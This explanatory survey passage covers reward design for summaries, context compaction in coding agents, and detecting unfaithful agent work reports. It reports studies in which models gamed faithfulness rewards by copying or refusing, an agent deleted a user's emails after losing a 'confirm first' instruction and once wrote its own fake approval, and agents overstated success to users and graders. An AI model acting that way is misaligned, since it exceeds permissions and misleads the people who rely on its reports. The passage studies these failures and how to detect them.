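In the strictest setting, the model repeated each check five times and kept only the solutions that passed every time.

On programming problems, training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions lowered its scores on both tests, while training on the best filtered sets raised them by 4.2 and 6.7 points. In an earlier study that Lee and Liang cite, however, unfiltered training improved programming. In maths, filtering with the full set of checks raised the score on the 2026 AIME from 59.3% to 69.3%, while filtering only for correctness raised it to 64.7%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained less and got slightly worse on one science test.

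Such a filter can help even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct, and the filter passes 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 48 correct solutions and 12 wrong ones, so the share of correct solutions rises from 60% to 80%. But the model judged those 12 wrong solutions correct, and training on them could make it more confident in their errors, a risk that Lee and Liang acknowledge.

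### What can replace the answer key for prose

A shortened essay or piece of advice has no final answer to check, but a developer can compare it with the original to find fabrications and missing facts, using the methods described earlier. A filter could keep a shortened version only if the original supports every claim in it and it includes every fact and condition on a list that a person has approved.

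Such a filter checks only the shortening. To avoid reinforcing false claims in the original, a developer needs either a separate fact check or questions whose answers are already known to be right.

Choosing the shortest version that passes is also much riskier for prose than for maths. Suppose a model writes eight short versions of an answer, each with a 10% chance of dropping an important condition, and the checker misses 40% of those omissions. Each version then has a 4% chance of being faulty and still passing. If the developer picks a passing version at random, the chance that it is faulty is 0.04 ÷ 0.94, or about 4%. But dropping a condition shortens the text. If faulty versions are always shorter than sound ones, the shortest passing version will be faulty whenever any faulty version passes. The chance of that is 1 − 0.96⁸, or about 28%.

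The figures are invented, but a checker that misses only 40% of omissions would be better than the ones Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes. A safer rule is to set a target length and choose at random among the versions that pass the check and meet it, or to choose the one that keeps the most key facts.

### Rewarding summaries for what they preserve

A developer can score the summaries a model writes and use the scores as a reward, instead of collecting good short texts for the model to imitate. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) base the reward on whether someone could rebuild the source from the summary. They train a small, 2-billion-parameter model to summarise the session records of other models' agents.

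The training works as follows:

1. The small model summarises the older part of a session record.
2. A program divides that part into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random.
3. A second model, whose weights never change, tries to rebuild the hidden blocks from the summary and everything still visible.
4. A third model compares each rebuilt block with the original. It estimates the share of the original that was recovered (recall, *r*) and the share of the rebuilt text that the original supports (precision, *p*).

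For *n* hidden blocks and a summary *S*, the reward is

*R*(*S*) = (1/*n*) Σ(*r*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ) − λ × |*S*| ÷ *L*ₘₐₓ.

In the last term, which penalises length, |*S*| is the length of the summary, *L*ₘₐₓ is the maximum allowed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The small model writes eight summaries of each record, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose a summary uses half the permitted length. One hidden block is recovered with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.9, and another with 0.4 and 0.7. Recall plus precision averages 1.4 across the two blocks, so with λ = 0.1 the reward is 1.4 − 0.05 = 1.35. A shorter summary uses 30% of the permitted length but lowers the second block's recall to 0.3. Its reward is 1.35 − 0.03 = 1.32, so the longer summary scores higher. With λ = 0.5, the rewards become 1.15 for the longer summary and 1.20 for the shorter one,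 so the shorter one has the higher reward. In the experiments, a penalty of 0.1 gave the best results, and stronger penalties made the model discard useful information.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same small model with a more obvious reward, a judge's direct rating of each summary. They then gave agents the summaries in place of the older history on two tests, one of web research (DeepSearchQA) and one of software repair (SWE-bench Verified). A third test, LongMemEval-S, asks questions about long past conversations. All scores run from 0 to 1:

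| What the model worked from | Web research | Software repair | Past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries before training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Summaries trained on a judge's rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Summaries trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| The full record | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Reconstruction gave the best summaries on all three tests. Training on the judge's rating made the summaries worse for answering questions about past conversations, so a judge can rate a summary highly even when it lacks what its reader needs. But the gap between 0.47 and 0.77 is large, and even the best summaries lost much of the information needed to answer the questions.

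The reward has the advantage that nobody has to list the important facts, but it doesn't distinguish them from unimportant ones. A record of 16,000 tokens has about 32 blocks, of which 16 are hidden. If the instruction "delete nothing until I confirm" makes up 3% of one hidden block, failing to recover it lowers the average by roughly 0.03 ÷ 16, or 0.002, on a scale that goes up to 2. Random variation in the judge's estimates could easily be larger than that. If the block with the instruction is visible, leaving the instruction out of the summary doesn't lower the reward at all. A developer could correct for this by always hiding the user's instructions and giving them extra weight.

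### Rewards that a model can earn by copying

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that models can raise a reward for faithfulness without becoming any more reliable. This happened even though rewarding faithfulness seems safer than rewarding a judge's general impression, because a checker compares each sentence with a source. The models answered questions using passages from a search, and the reward was the share of sentences that the passages supported.

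A sentence copied from a passage nearly always passes. If a share ρ of an answer's sentences are copied, the checker supports a share *s*꜀ of the copied sentences and a share *s*ₐ of those the model wrote itself, then

reward = *s*ₐ + ρ(*s*꜀ − *s*ₐ).

If copied sentences score *s*꜀ = 0.96 and the model's own sentences score *s*ₐ = 0.85, increasing the share of copied sentences from 20% to 80% raises the reward from 0.872 to 0.938, even though the model's own sentences are as unreliable as before.

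Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward and then tried two common defences. One penalised the model for drifting away from its original behaviour, and the other penalised copying. They also counted empty sentences, which the question alone is enough to support. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column gives the average score for containing the expected short answers:

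| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

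The plain reward produced short, mostly copied answers that were less useful than before. The penalty for drift stopped the extra copying, but the model refused more than twice as many questions. With the penalty for copying, the model refused most questions. Each penalty blocked only one of the ways the model could avoid risky sentences.

Their own solution credits only sentences that the model wrote itself, that say more than the question does, and that the passages support. Training then compares each sentence with all the others written for the same question, so a copied sentence gets no benefit from appearing in a good answer. On average across five sets of questions, the error rate in Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, while the number of its own supported sentences per answer rose from 2.2 to 3.0. The model still hardly ever refuses, even when the passages don't contain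 the answer.

Copying is less of a fault in a summary, since well-chosen sentences from the source can make a good one. The greater risk for summaries is the drop in length from 74 words to 14. A single copied sentence already gets the full score for support, so adding a reward for brevity would increase the incentive to copy just one. A faithfulness reward for summaries therefore needs to be paired with a reward for key-fact recall. The reconstruction reward covers both because it includes precision and recall.

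### When the model writes the grading criteria

Instead of rewarding answers for their overall similarity to a summary, a developer could turn the summary into a list of criteria, such as "states the time limit for a refund", and reward answers that meet them. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested whether a model judges better with criteria it writes itself. Tulu 3 8B and Qwen3-8B were given a question and two answers, but no summary, and wrote checklists of yes-or-no questions. Versions of the same models trained as judges then used the checklists to pick the better answer. The worse answer in each pair was more polished, so the judges could not rely on style.

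Most checklists barely changed the probability that the judge gave to the better answer. For Tulu 3, the checklists that did have an effect were harmful much more often than helpful.

GPT-5 then rated the checklists, and the researchers compared judging accuracy on 300 pairs that had at least one good checklist and one poor one:

| Checklist | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
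| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Poor checklists lowered the judges' accuracy by more than 10 points, so the judges were clearly using them. The gains from good checklists are harder to obtain in practice, because GPT-5 rated the checklists partly by how well they separated the better answer from the worse one. Rating them this way requires already knowing which answer is better, and a developer who needs a judge doesn't know that.

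Kawabata and Sugawara train the judge to decide whether a checklist is helpful and to ignore it if not. Across four tests, these judges averaged 58.3% accuracy for Tulu 3 and 78.5% for Qwen3, compared with 55.0% and 74.7% for judges trained without checklists. This training also relies on outside information, because people's preferences between pairs of answers determine which checklists count as helpful.

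### Frozen and updated references

Training can last for many rounds, so a developer has to decide whether the reference should change along with the model. Ruan and colleagues use a frozen copy of the original model throughout. Zhang and colleagues also freeze the model that rebuilds the hidden blocks, because if it learned together with the summariser, the two might develop abbreviations that no other model could read. Tang and colleagues, in one part of their reinforcement learning, penalise the model for moving too far from a reference copy, but they replace that copy with the latest version every 400 steps so that it stays relevant as the model improves.

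Keeping the references fixed limits the damage from omissions. Suppose a model loses 5% of the conditions in its answers each time it shortens them. If the references are the original model's short versions, training pulls the model towards answers that keep 95% of the conditions, however long training continues. If the updated model rewrites the references in each round and then trains on them, only about 60% of the conditions (0.95¹⁰) remain after ten rounds. Real losses might slow down once the conditions that are easiest to drop are gone, though the losses didn't always level off in the repeated paraphrases that Belem and colleagues studied.

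A frozen reference preserves the original model's faults. If the model later learns to include a condition that the reference lacks, its better answers will match the reference less well and may lose reward.

Updated references also make omissions harder to notice. For example, the shop's chatbot offers a refund within 30 days on shoes the customer hasn't worn outside. If its short version omits the condition about wear, training on that version makes the chatbot more likely to omit it from full answers. If the next round's full answer lacks the condition, a faithful summary will lack it too, and a checker that compares the two will find nothing wrong.

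When a model trains on its own shortened outputs, only a comparison with something outside that loop can reveal whether its answers are losing necessary conditions. A developer could set aside a few hundred questions before training, have people list the conditions a good answer to each must contain, and count how many the model still includes after every round. The updated model should write new references only if that count hasn't fallen.

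## Relying on an agent's summary of its own session and work

Continuing from a summary is riskier than judging or training with one, because the agent can no longer check the summary against the session. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent has no sign that it was given.

### How compaction works

*Context Compaction Theory* describes the loop that most coding agents run, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI:

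1. The agent program puts its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into one text, the context, and sends it to the model.
2. The model replies, often with a request to use a tool, such as reading a file.
3. The program runs the tool, adds the reply and the result to the context, and sends everything to the model again.
4. When the model replies without requesting a tool, the program shows the reply to the user and waits for the next message.
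5. If the context gets too long at any point, the program asks a model to summarise it. The summary replaces the history, and the loop continues.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix an error in a file called main.py. The agent reads the file, changes line 42 and runs the tests. Some tests fail, and the long output triggers compaction. The agent may then leave the bug unfixed if the summary mentions the change but not the failures, or work out the same fix again if the summary mentions only the failures.

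The program often keeps the full history on disk, but sending it all to the model again would defeat the purpose of summarising it. Summarising the full history again for every message would be slow and expensive. With Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary would cost about $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Agents therefore keep the existing summary, and the next compaction summarises it together with the newer work.

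A bad summary is hard to detect from an agent's later behaviour, because the agent acts consistently with whatever the summary contains. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from real sessions. One agent had partly verified that the answer to a search was "Tom" and had two other names left to check. The summary listed only the other two, so the agent investigated those and never returned to Tom. Another agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave a second file alone. Its summary described the task as removing the function everywhere, so the agent did that and broke the program. About 90% of the failures in the study were omissions like the first.

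### Leaving the next actions unchanged

The checks described earlier compare a summary with its source, but the facts an agent needs depend on what it does next. A more direct standard is whether the agent takes the same next actions with the summary as it would with the full history.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ReSum*, state a condition of this kind formally. Let *q* be the task, *H* the history and *S*(*H*) the text from which the model continues after summarising. If *p* gives the probability of each possible continuation, the error introduced by the summary is

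Δ = *D*[*p*(· | *q*, *H*) ‖ *p*(· | *q*, *S*(*H*))],

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They call the summary δ-faithful if Δ is no larger than a chosen limit δ. Unlike faithfulness to a source text, this condition also covers omissions that change what the agent does.

For example, suppose a user has told an agent to delete no emails without confirmation. With the full history, the agent would ask for confirmation with a probability of 98% and delete an email with a probability of 2%. After a summary that omits the instruction, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, so

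Δ = 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.60) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.40) ≈ 0.42.

After a summary that keeps the instruction, the probabilities might be 97% and 3%, and Δ would be about 0.002. A limit of 0.01 would accept this summary and reject the first.

*ReSum* assumes the condition in a proof but does not measure it. The researchers trained models to pause and summarise while solving maths problems, with the earlier reasoning still in view, so an omission does little harm because the model can look back. The condition is much harder to meet when compaction removes the history.

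*RECAP* applies the same idea to compaction and uses it in training. After each compaction, the agent continues from its summary. The training program then calculates the probability that the same model would have assigned to each token of that continuation given the full history. The program gives a higher reward to summaries that change the agent's behaviour less. It also trains the agent to act on the summary as it would have acted on the full history. Adding this to the usual reward for completing tasks raised the scores of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 4.6 percentage points in web research and 4.3 in software repair.

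*RECAP* measures the divergence in the opposite direction, starting from what the agent does with the summary. In the email example, this gives

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.98) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.02) ≈ 0.90,

more than twice the earlier figure. This direction gives more weight to actions that the full history would have made very unlikely, which suits instructions about what an agent must not do.

Judging a summary by whether it keeps the agent's next actions unchanged has two weaknesses. If the agent was about to make a mistake, a summary that meets this standard leads it to make the same mistake. The result also depends on how many actions the test covers. If the summary omits an instruction about deleting emails, the agent's behaviour may not change while it is still reading them.

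### Losing the user's instructions

An instruction such as "delete nothing until I confirm" is a side constraint, which limits how the agent may do a task without being part of the goal. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such constraints survive compaction. Their first experiment followed a user's public report that an agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting.

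An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, was asked to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete. The request included "don't act until I tell you to", but the software did not prevent the agent from deleting emails. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it. The agent then resumed in response to a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletions.

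In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). These rates are less certain than they look, because the researchers made only 20 summaries and continued from each one five times.

Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and used the delete tool at the same time.

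Wang and colleagues then ran a larger test with 15 constraints, such as "use metric, not imperial". They inserted each one into the first user message of 50 long sessions of each of three kinds, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained it. A person who checked 50 of these verdicts agreed with all of them. Each summarising model used a general prompt from Anthropic or the Pi prompt, which has a heading for constraints and preferences, or was tested with both:

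| Summariser | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The sessions were about 100,000 tokens long, except those for GPT-5.4 mini, which were about 220,000. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. That average includes two methods that don't write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes less informative words. Both lost nearly all the constraints, and without them the average is about 23%. The chat sessions may have been unusually hard because each one joined about 128 separate conversations, but every constraint began with "For the rest of this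 session", so it clearly still applied.

A model can evidently lose most constraints even when it summarises its own session. The agent in the research sessions ran on gpt-oss-120b, and that same model kept only 8.4% of the constraints when it summarised the sessions with Anthropic's prompt. Gemma and Qwen kept even fewer, but that may be because they are worse at summarising, not because another model wrote the sessions.

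The researchers added these constraints to finished sessions, so the agents never worked under them or had a reason to repeat them. A second test avoided this problem by using 126 constraints from real GitHub issues that coding agents had worked on. The best summariser kept 28.6% of the constraints.

### Whether the agent still follows the constraint

An agent may follow a constraint by chance after losing it, or break one that the summary kept. Wang and colleagues therefore gave a model a choice between two actions, one of which broke the constraint, such as sending an email instead of showing a draft. They measured how often it chose correctly in three situations: after compaction (*c*), with the full history but no constraint (*c*₀), and with the constraint restated directly after the summary (*c*₁). From these they calculated

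effective retention = (*c* − *c*₀) ÷ (*c*₁ − *c*₀).

A score of 0 means giving the constraint before compaction had no effect, and 1 means it worked as well as restating it afterwards. For tool-use sessions that gpt-oss-120b summarised with Anthropic's prompt, the rate was 46.1% without the constraint, 58.5% when it was given before compaction, and 98.3% when it was restated afterwards. Effective retention was therefore (58.5 − 46.1) ÷ (98.3 − 46.1), or about 24%.

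Compaction explains only part of the shortfall. When the model had the full history, including the constraint, it chose correctly only 65.1% of the time, which would be 36% on the same scale. A model can easily overlook an instruction at the start of a very long session, even when it is still in the history.

Compaction had a larger effect when the model could act freely with tools instead of choosing between two answers. In a test with six of the constraints, the model complied 73.4% of the time with the full history, 31.8% after compaction, and 27.8% when it had never received the constraint.

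Users can make a summary somewhat more likely to keep their constraints. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the constraints from the first message of a tool-use session, 57% of those from the middle and 80% of those from the last message. Calling a constraint important also helped, raising retention from 24% to 38% in one comparison. Repeating a constraint helped too, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

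### Keeping instructions outside the summary

Explicitly asking the summariser to preserve every constraint helps but isn't enough. In the chat sessions, it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

Wang and colleagues got much better results by storing the constraints separately. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains an instruction meant to last. If so, the model adds a one-sentence statement of the instruction to a list. The program attaches the list to the summary after every compaction.

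The list contained 90–95% of the constraints, depending on the kind of session. Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%, close to the rate when the researchers restated the constraint themselves. Extraction took at most 13 seconds per session on average. The small model's task is easier than the summariser's because it looks for instructions in one message at a time, and later compactions never rewrite its list.

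The test checked only whether the inserted constraint was on the list, not how many other sentences the model recorded by mistake. The method also only adds constraints, so if the user later writes "go ahead and delete them", the old instruction stays on the list. A developer would need some way to remove it.

When users write little, a simpler solution is to keep their messages word for word and summarise only the rest. *RECAP* does this with the original task. Keeping every user message is less practical in long chats, which averaged 257 user messages in the experiment.

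Neither approach guarantees that the agent will obey. Even when the researchers repeated the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. For actions that are hard to reverse, having the software block the tool until the user confirms is safer, because this doesn't depend on the summary or on the model obeying.

### Good scores despite lost rules

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* provides evidence both for and against letting a model summarise its own session. The study used more capable models, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on tasks that take hours. The agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from scratch or trained small language models.

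By default, the model doing the task also wrote the summaries. The researchers compared this with four alternatives:

- deleting old tool output as well as summarising
- saving the full history in a file that the agent could reopen
- removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarising
- having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries.

None of these produced better task scores than the default. When Haiku wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing papers fell from 59% to 43% and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 38% to 18%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same. Haiku is smaller than the GPT models and comes from a different company, so the losses don't prove that models work best from summaries they wrote themselves. Each comparison covered only a few tasks with two runs each, so a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

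Saving the history in a file didn't help either, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell to about 24%. One possible reason is that an agent won't look for missing information until it detects a possible gap.

The program-building tasks had three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the agent was prompted to include constraints that should persist. Averaged over all its summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

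An agent can lose rules and still score well because it can reread its code on disk to see what it has built. The rules, however, were only in the first message. The study does not show that losing the rules led agents to break them. The agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction.

Summaries preserved many more instructions in real coding sessions. In 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, 81% of 269 user constraints survived the next compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change.

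The gap between 81% and the 17% that Wang and colleagues found is probably due mostly to the type of constraint. Most instructions in real sessions concern the current work, and many describe the product. The inserted constraints usually had nothing to do with the session. The 17% figure is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary coding, but it may be more accurate for a general instruction that a user gives once and expects the agent to remember.

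### Summaries of summaries

About a third of the rules in the program-building tasks were missing after one compaction. After ten, about 36% of the rules remained (1.07 of 3). If each compaction had independently removed a third of the remaining rules, under 2% would have been left, or (2/3)¹⁰.

A model's losses of rules over repeated compactions are not independent. A rule that survives the first compaction is then in a short summary instead of at the start of a long session, so the model may be more likely to keep it in the next one. Some models also keep rules much more reliably than others.

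Part of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 missing rules may also come from a different mix of models among the runs that reach ten compactions. At the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run and GPT-5.3-Codex 28, compared with about 5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT models therefore probably account for more of the later summaries, and they also lost more rules. Following the same runs from their first compaction to their tenth would show how much of the rise comes from the mix of models.

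Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied repeated rewriting over many more rounds. Two small models translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times, starting each round from the previous result. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined. In the version after 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

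Llama 3.1 8B lost facts from news articles about four and a half times as fast when translating them through Thai as through French. Lower temperatures and stricter prompts reduced the loss but didn't stop it.

Compaction differs from this experiment in ways that could make it better or worse. An agent often summarises in the language of the session and can correct some errors by rereading its files, but it also has to shorten the text and adds new work between summaries. In both cases, each round starts from the previous version, so a lost detail can be recovered only from another source.

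### Checking the summary against the agent's next steps

Normally, an agent waits while a model summarizes its session. Slipstream, a system built by Chen and colleagues, lets the agent keep working from the full history in the meantime. The agent takes two to four more steps on average before the summary is ready, and those steps can be used to test whether the summary contains what the agent needed.

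A model judge compares the summary with the new steps to check whether the summary contains the facts and constraints that the agent used, and whether it would support the same plan. In the search for a first name, the agent would have continued to verify Tom, so the judge could detect that Tom was missing from the summary. If the judge rejects a summary, the system uses the judge's explanation to repair it. The agent then continues from the summary and the steps it has just taken.

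Slipstream raised task success in every configuration, by 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points in web research and 2.6 to 8.8 in software repair. Letting the agent keep working during compaction without checking the summary saved time but didn't improve success, so the gain came from checking and repairing the summaries. Much smaller judges worked nearly as well as the default judge, which was the same model as the agent.

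The judge rejected only 5–9% of the summaries in software repair, but this could still produce such a gain because each task can involve several compactions. If a task has five compactions and the judge rejects 7% of summaries, the chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%.

This check's main weakness is that it covers only a few steps. In software repair, 88% of the errors that changed the agent's behaviour did so within three steps, but a constraint can matter much later. If an agent spends the next four steps reading emails, it may do nothing that depends on the instruction not to delete them. Slipstream is therefore better suited to catching lost facts about the current work, while standing instructions are better kept in a separate list.

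### Reports on finished work

When an agent finishes a task, it usually reports what it did. Like a compaction summary, this report is a short account of the session by the model that did the work, and the user or another agent may rely on it without reading the session record. If compaction has already removed part of the session, the agent's report on that part may be based on an earlier summary.

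*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not support all of it. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 57 of those reports had three or more. The true share could be higher, since some claims could not be settled from the records. The developers in SWE-chat chose to share their sessions, so they may not be typical.

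Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims by type of error, using a different set of cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported an action, number or test result, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited work or evidence to the wrong thing. Some claims belonged to more than one category. Overstated success may be less common among errors in reports generally, because these cases depend on users noticing a problem, and a feature that doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong explanation.

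The agents had often done real work. One merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another ran a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the line of output showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", but that line can appear even when the program has found errors.

In a third case, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated version of the program it connects to, then told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin froze the next time the user tried it. To be accurate, the agent needed to report that the plugin had passed a simulated test but that nobody had tried it in the real program. Leaving out the limits of the evidence made the report misleading, as it did in the summaries that dropped a "might".

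Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took less than six minutes.

### Comparing reports with the record

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the record of everything before it. It divides the report into claims and looks for evidence on each one. It checks whether the work covered every part of a task that the report claims is complete. For a test result, it checks what the output showed and whether the test used the right version of the code. It then gives a verdict with its reasons and the relevant passages, so a person can check them.

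The researchers compared it with the same model using a simple request to find unfaithful claims. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 93.06% |
| Simple request | 289 | 78 | 80.42% |

F1 combines the share of unfaithful claims that a method catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for faithful claims, so a method can't do well just by accepting every claim. FaithDetector scored 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones.

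FaithDetector still missed 63 unfaithful claims, about one in eight. Some of its false alarms came from requiring too much evidence. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The command normally does so, but the detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards.

The detector checks only claims in the report, so an agent could avoid a warning by not mentioning a failed test. The detector also needs the full record, so developers should save it outside the agent's context before compaction removes any of it.

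### When a grader trusts the report

Unfaithful reports are a particular problem when a grader uses them to decide whether an agent succeeded. A grader that credits an agent for saying it succeeded gives that credit even when the work doesn't support the claim.

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability *q* and always reports success. A grader detects a false report with probability *c* and otherwise believes it. If success earns 1 point and detected failure earns 0, the agent's average reward is

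*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

An honest agent that succeeds 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.60. If the grader detects 20% of false reports, an equally capable agent that always claims success earns 0.92. Succeeding 70% of the time would raise the second agent's reward only to 0.94. Training with this grader would therefore encourage false claims much more strongly than better work. If the grader never checked the record, better work would not raise the second agent's reward at all.

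A good detector reduces the incentive to report false success but doesn't remove it. If the grader detects 87% of false reports, roughly FaithDetector's rate for individual claims, an agent that always claims success still averages about 0.65 points. The grader would have to subtract at least 0.15 points for each detected false report for honest reporting to score equally well. That assumes the detection rate stays the same, but Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

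They cite a case in which training rewarded this kind of claim. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the output of software tools, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. A model judge gave it higher scores, although its predictions were no more accurate. But persuasive wording doesn't always mislead judges. In another experiment they cite, persuasive replies with no relevant content won less than 1% of comparisons.

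Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the work and the report separately, with both scores based on the record. To test a grader, they suggest giving it three reports on the same work: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that is needlessly cautious. The work should get the same score each time, and only the accurate report should get full marks for reporting. The test includes a cautious report because a grader that penalises only false claims would teach agents to leave out things they had achieved.
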